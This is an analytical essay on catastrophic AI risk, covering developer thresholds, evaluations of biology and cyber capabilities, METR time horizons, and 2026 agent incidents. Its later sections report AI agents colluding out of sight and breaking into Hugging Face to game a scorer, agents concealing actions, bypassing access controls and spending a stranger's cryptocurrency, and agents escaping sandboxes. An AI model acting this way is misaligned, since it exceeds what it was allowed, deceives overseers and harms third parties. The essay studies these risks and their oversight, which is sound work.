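| Biological and chemical weapons | *Known weapons:* significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *New weapons:* replaces one of the few hundred top specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | *High:* gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without people. | Critical levels for misuse, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
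| Cyberattacks | No threshold | *High:* automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal. | Critical levels for misuse |
| AI beyond human control | People rely on the AI heavily and give it extensive access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. | No threshold. OpenAI studies long autonomous action, self-replication, undermining of safeguards and sandbagging as "research categories". | Covers AI that might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down |
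| Automated AI research | Replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. | *High:* equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | Speeds up AI research to potentially destabilising levels |

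Developers disagree about which routes to catastrophe belong on the list. Google DeepMind includes a capability level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

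OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year matters because if testers compared each model only with the one before it, every increase in ability could look small even as the total grew large.

The research thresholds differ more than their wording suggests. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, on the same baseline, would be 9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59,000-fold. A company running three times as fast as before could therefore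 cross Anthropic's line while failing OpenAI's speed test for Critical. (Anthropic determined in November that it had met its own threshold, on expectations about future models, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports.)

None of these thresholds is defined in terms of consciousness, feelings or human-like understanding. They also don't require a model to beat people at everything, learn as a child does, or find its way around a kitchen. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion objects that intelligence is not a measurable quantity, so it makes little sense to talk of machines exceeding human intelligence. That may be a fair complaint about the word "superintelligence", but the developers have mostly named tasks, and a tester doesn't need to define intelligence to see whether a model completes a cyberattack. The same test can check a sceptic's prediction that a model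 without understanding would fail.

The same essay argues that self-improvement must level off, as nearly all real processes do. That is probably true, but OpenAI's Critical level requires only a few months of progress at fivefold speed, which could happen long before improvement levels off. The essay also accepts that AI could help design deadly viruses, but adds that the danger exists without AI. OpenAI tries to allow for this by tracking only harms that people could not already cause, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.

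### "No one has shown a path to extinction"

The thresholds are set far below extinction. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who took Pinker's side in 2022, thinks nobody has shown how harm on that scale would lead to extinction.

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus doubts that machines are trying to take over, now or soon, and says they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be eventually. He argues that even if they had the motive and the intelligence, and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every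 human being. He has never seen a sophisticated attempt from the people who issue the warnings. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best effort so far, but finds its extinction scenario weak. He adds that such writers underestimate people and know little about how wars work.

Yudkowsky usually answers demands for a detailed path to catastrophe with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the program. On this view, people would have to think like a superintelligence to describe the path in detail.

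The chess analogy counters the demand for an exact script, but chess is a closed game in which both sides start with equal forces. The best chess program will lose to a decent amateur if it starts with only a king and the amateur has a full set. Whether a superintelligence would start with enough resources to win depends on factories, weapons, power supplies and human defences, all of which people can study. A system might also win without killing everyone, by taking control of a country or most of the world and leaving billions alive.

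In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. One of them, Michael Vermeer, calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions, as the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports. He and his colleagues could not rule extinction out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome large obstacles. According to Breakthrough Journal, they did rule out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. They thought extinction through the climate was possible, since AI might secretly produce huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. The journal finds it odd that an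 AI able to commandeer industry in secret could not also build more warheads.

Marcus's objection is therefore a reason to be less confident in any particular forecast of extinction. It does not make catastrophe unlikely, and he does not think it does. In October he told Fox Business that AI will lead to deaths and that self-regulation by companies is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

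OpenAI applies a similar test when deciding which dangers to track formally. It must be able to identify a causal pathway from an ability to severe harm, and a way to measure that ability. In 2025 it decided that biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research met its criteria, but that self-replicating AI did not yet. That decision gives Marcus some support on self-replication, the route he doubts most, but it doesn't support his doubts about the others.

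### "Software need not be autonomous"

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal have long argued with environmentalists about predictions of technological doom, and they distrust estimates of the probability of extinction. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But they argue that this should not reassure us, because governments or criminals can do terrible damage with software that is neither autonomous nor self-aware. They also reject extinction as the standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if humanity survived.

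A sceptic can reply that a tool needs a user, and few people want to kill thousands of strangers. Most of those who do lack the materials, the patience or the skill. Vermeer likewise emphasises that the disasters RAND studied all require human action. This is a good reason to expect fewer attacks than the number of people with chatbot access might suggest. It is a weaker reason to think that models are unable to cause a catastrophe, because a capable model would supply the missing skill, and among hundreds of millions of users some will want to kill on this scale, even if the desire is very rare.

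A risk critic may object that autonomy still matters a great deal. If every attack needs a malicious person, a company can screen its users, watch for suspicious requests and help the police. These measures don't stop a system that causes harm while carrying out an ordinary instruction. OpenAI's thresholds reflect both points. Its High level for biology involves no autonomy, while its Critical levels for biology and cyberattacks include systems that complete the whole process without people.

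### Who has to prove what?

Nobody can yet prove that advanced AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* puts it on those who warn of catastrophe. It criticizes, among others, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

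Its example of good practice comes from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

The example supports the other side at least as well. The people building the bomb did the calculation themselves before the test, without waiting for outsiders to prove that the sky would burn. They also had equations that put a limit on the danger. Nobody has anything comparable for a language model, so developers have to rely on tests that might miss something.

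*Homeland Security Newswire* has a stronger argument about arithmetic. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people works out at 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who may pick a small probability without defending it can justify almost any restriction. The severity of an outcome is not evidence of how likely it is. But small probabilities offered as reassurance need the same scrutiny. Even if each of 100 systems a developer releases carries only a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%, assuming the risks are independent.

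The developers have accepted much of the burden on paper. At each of its thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the relevant catastrophe won't follow, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone if competitors don't. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached a critical level, and for advanced AI research abilities it extends this to large-scale use inside the company. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said of its coming model Astra that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. It took precautions because it could not show inability, before it had shown that the danger was real. (By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.)

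On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

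The weak point is who judges the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time and that a standard as flexible as a "strong argument" ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Clymer and colleagues suggest a process like a trial, in which evaluators also hear a "risk case" from someone arguing that the system is dangerous.

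Developers should have to show that the systems they release are safe. They choose to take the risk, they profit from it, and they have models and test records that outsiders lack. A developer that cannot show a model is safe needs stronger safeguards or should wait, even though the model may not be dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in five is making a different claim and should give reasons for the number, as Marcus rightly asks. If the reasons are unconvincing, readers should trust the number less, but developers still have to show that their models are safe.

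## What do tests show that today's models can do?

Each route to catastrophe requires different skills, so researchers test those skills separately. They have tested biology and cyberattacks most, and in biology two kinds of test give nearly opposite impressions of what models can do.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, covers practical problems in virus research, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Experts with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

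A later test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, gave similar results. It covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts picked because someone might use them as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer of the Beam model, compares 13 models on this test. They scored between 48% and 61%, while human experts had scored 31%. The developer also ran the VCT, but used only the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images, so it did not test interpreting images, a skill that matters in a laboratory.

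A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's question. But several of the developers' biology thresholds concern uplift, or how much a model helps people, and measuring that requires watching people do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though participants used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

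A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without. The models seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74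 to 2.6.

The trial did not show that models are useless to novices. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a very large effect, since the pooled estimate makes an effect above 2.6-fold unlikely.

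When novices work only on a computer, models help them much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which people without expertise worked on biology questions and coding problems. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT they scored 28% with models and 5% without, and on the pathogen test they scored 41% with models and 10% without. With models, the novices scored higher than experts had on these tests, though the two groups may not have answered the same set of questions.

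One reason for the disagreement is that whoever writes a test question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the task that involved assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and people who used them requested the right materials about as often as people who didn't. Forty per cent of the people with access to the models never uploaded an image. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

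Small improvements are also hard to detect when a procedure is long. Suppose 60% of novices complete the first of three stages, 30% of those complete the second, and 30% of those complete the third, so about 5% finish. If a model raises the first figure to 75%, about 7% finish. Among 77 people, that is one extra success, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck.

The laboratory trial is therefore the better guide to what a lone beginner could have done in mid-2025. The knowledge tests may be more relevant to trained people, who can ask precise questions and discard bad answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models have improved since and people are getting better at using them. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

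The leading developers had strengthened their safeguards before this trial came out. Anthropic was the first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with extra protections against misuse for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one of Anthropic's own small trials, which was again a test on paper, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

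OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons, and added safeguards while it continued testing. None of the three companies said at that point that it had demonstrated the dangerous ability. Their safeguards show that they were no longer confident their models lacked the ability, which is weaker evidence than a finding that the models had it.

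### Breaking into computer networks

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, partly because testers can let a model attempt the whole task. With enough computers, they can build a fake company network and see whether the model takes it over. It would be unsafe to run the equivalent biology test, in which a novice tries to make a dangerous virus with a model's help.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided against a general release, although its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave some technology companies and other organisations access so they could fix their products first.

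The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a piece of text in a flawed system and the model has to break in and find it. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model could complete any of those before April 2025.

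The other kind of test is a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In ten attempts, Mythos Preview took over the entire network three times and completed 22 steps on average, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary on the security blog AppSec Adventures. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

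AISI tested a newer version about a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that simulation before. The increase from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able versions would differ at least that much about 37% of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is more informative.

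Both simulations were easier than an attack on a careful organisation. The Decoder notes that the original test included no active defenders or security monitoring. In a real company, an intruder may set off an alarm at any of the 32 steps, and people will then try to remove the intruder. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

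That limit is important, but if 1,000 real networks were as weak as the simulated one, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would still take over about 300 of them. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on whether hospitals, power companies and banks have networks that weak, and on how quickly they recover.

OpenAI has gone furthest in concluding that a model has a dangerous ability. In February 2026 it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution. Seven months later it concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. OpenAI was judging its own model, but it had commercial reasons to reach the opposite conclusion. The claim that no current model has a catastrophe-relevant ability is harder to defend for cyberattacks than for biology.

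### How METR measures long tasks

Simulated attacks are one example of a long task. To compare models across many such tasks, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It usually averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates for some tasks.
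2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program or agreed scoring rule decides whether it succeeded. People check for attempts in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve passes through 50% is the time horizon.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so they fall to a quarter each time the tasks become four times as long. A logistic curve has this pattern. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of a task, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. In this example, *H* is four hours and *b* is 1. The agent's 80% horizon is one hour.

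Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR uses the logarithm of a task's length. This treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from 10 hours to 20, which makes sense if difficulty grows in proportion to length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people about two hours, not that it can work alone for that long. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's tests on tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

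Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for successive leading models, and METR added Mythos Preview in May:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more |

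Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster after 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April 2026 two forecasters put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. They admit that the measure has flaws but consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

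By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

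### How far to trust the time horizon

The estimates for the best models are very imprecise. Lee points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

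METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In November the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people and concluding that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the world.

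*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique from October, covers 228 tasks and finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall. But the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes, so doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount.

The choice of curve greatly affects estimates for tasks beyond the range that METR tested. For the agent in the example, the logistic curve gives a 9% chance of completing a 40-hour task. A constant failure rate, which Toby Ord examined in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives 0.1%, even though both curves give 50% at four hours. This part of the curve is the hardest to measure, but it is needed to judge whether an agent might occasionally complete a week-long attack.

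In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tests cover only software tasks. He also attributes much of the recent progress to added tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to better language models. These are strong arguments against replacing an engineer with an agent. They matter less for cyberattacks, because those are software tasks, and attackers can often retry them and use the same added tools.

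The most serious criticism of METR's tasks is that they come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while real work often has neither. METR accepts this, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal records to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks alone. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These results suggest that the agents' 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, is around two hours for real work at OpenAI. That is far below METR's figures for the best models.

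In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam adjusts for unclear or impossible tasks and estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam infers that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project may finish it up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates are for such experts, a 33-fold gap could shrink to little more than threefold. Even so, an agent that fails one in five real 16-minute tasks would need frequent checking. Many harmful projects resemble this messy work more than METR's tasks, because they involve other people, incomplete information and opponents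 who react.

### AI research and loss of control

The same records are also evidence about whether AI can automate AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which needs more judgement. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

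In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, so the best agents could compete on cost for small gains, but they fell behind as budgets grew.

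Yet AI can speed up AI companies' research without doing all of it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, with access to internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's help probably explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions, so outsiders cannot fully check those conclusions. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

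METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague to show much about the overall level of risk.

Loss of control is harder to test, because a model would need many abilities at once and a reason to use them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that leading models' success rate on simplified versions of steps towards copying themselves to other computers had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but it thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that year that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low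 but not negligible. Much more capable models have since replaced both. Agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 provide more recent but less controlled evidence.

| Route to catastrophe | Strongest evidence that the ability is present | Strongest evidence that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models beat experts on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Novices scored 28% on the VCT with models and 5% without. | Hong and colleagues found no increase in the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks, using models from mid-2025. |
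| Large cyberattacks | OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. | AISI's original test had no active defenders, and AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. |
| AI beyond human control | Leading models completed about 60% of simplified steps towards self-replication in 2025. Mythos Preview can do some software tasks that take people two working days. | AISI thought self-replication was unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Agents still fail often on long, unclear tasks. |
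| Automated AI research | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and agents made only small gains in the model-training contest. |

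## Do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show danger or poor engineering?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to.

OpenAI had set the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In less than a week, these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

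The agents were trying to cheat, though mostly not by stealing answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to fail them for getting the text the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check how they got the text, and the agents gained nothing from the attack.

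Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

### How much the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The period also excluded the last stage of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, which lasted until 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public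 information from the report, though the investigators say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. Nobody could read them all in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that same model made up about 5% of the agents, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators found several errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's work, expect that they missed others, and cannot rule out that it misled them. They worry that its summaries were too charitable or made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. The agents had also faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

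The message count comes from a stored log, so it is fairly reliable. The agents' goals are less certain, and they matter more to the dispute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind most of the attack.

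### What the agents could do, and why they did it

The incident is strong evidence of ability. The agents found previously unknown flaws in real software and reached dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a working company, whereas nobody was defending the network in the UK AI Security Institute's original simulated attack. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. The incident also weakens the argument that errors compound, because hundreds of agents could use whatever one of them discovered, and one agent's failure did not end the project.

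However, the conditions were unusually favourable to the agents. OpenAI had given some of them far more computing time than its customers can buy, and had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. A successful attack on one company doesn't show how the agents would do against a bank. The agents also showed poor judgement. They got in the way of each other's work, and hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Mitchell's term "jagged intelligence" describes this well, but the agents still successfully attacked Hugging Face.

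There is less evidence about the agents' motives, and it suggests a narrow aim. An AI reader classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found 97 seeking information about the scorer or access to it. The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents sought power or their own survival. Several risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

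Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in and a few refused. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. No agent tried to alert a human.

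The agents' reasoning includes words such as "altruistic" and "collective", which are easy to read too much into. A language model learns from human writing and will describe cooperation in human terms whatever is going on inside it. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, objects on the university's website to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of three successive "AI civilisations". Her objection is fair, but it concerns how people describe the behaviour, not whether the messages and the break-in happened.

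### The wider record

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected by May 2026, in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

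The list cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR kept only the most interesting examples from more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR also cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI warned against using its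 first reports to estimate how common such behaviour is, and that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed incidents involving its models. It said in July that they had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

### LeCun: the sandboxes leaked

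Yann LeCun blames these incidents on poor engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

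OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. In a later test, giving agents the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

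LeCun's argument is weaker when he says that the agents did what people asked. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that they would fail if they used anything else, though OpenAI has not published the exact wording. His remark makes more sense if "asked" means "rewarded", since training may have taught the models that cheating is rewarded.

If the trouble is poor engineering, serious incidents should become rarer as companies improve their sandboxes and monitoring, even as models become more capable. They should also occur mainly in tests that lack the usual safeguards. Repeated break-ins from well-built environments, or serious incidents in ordinary use with every safeguard on, would be evidence against LeCun's view. METR believes that most of its 24 public cases happened during real use, which fits his view less well. But it also believes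 that routine monitoring could have caught them all, which supports him.

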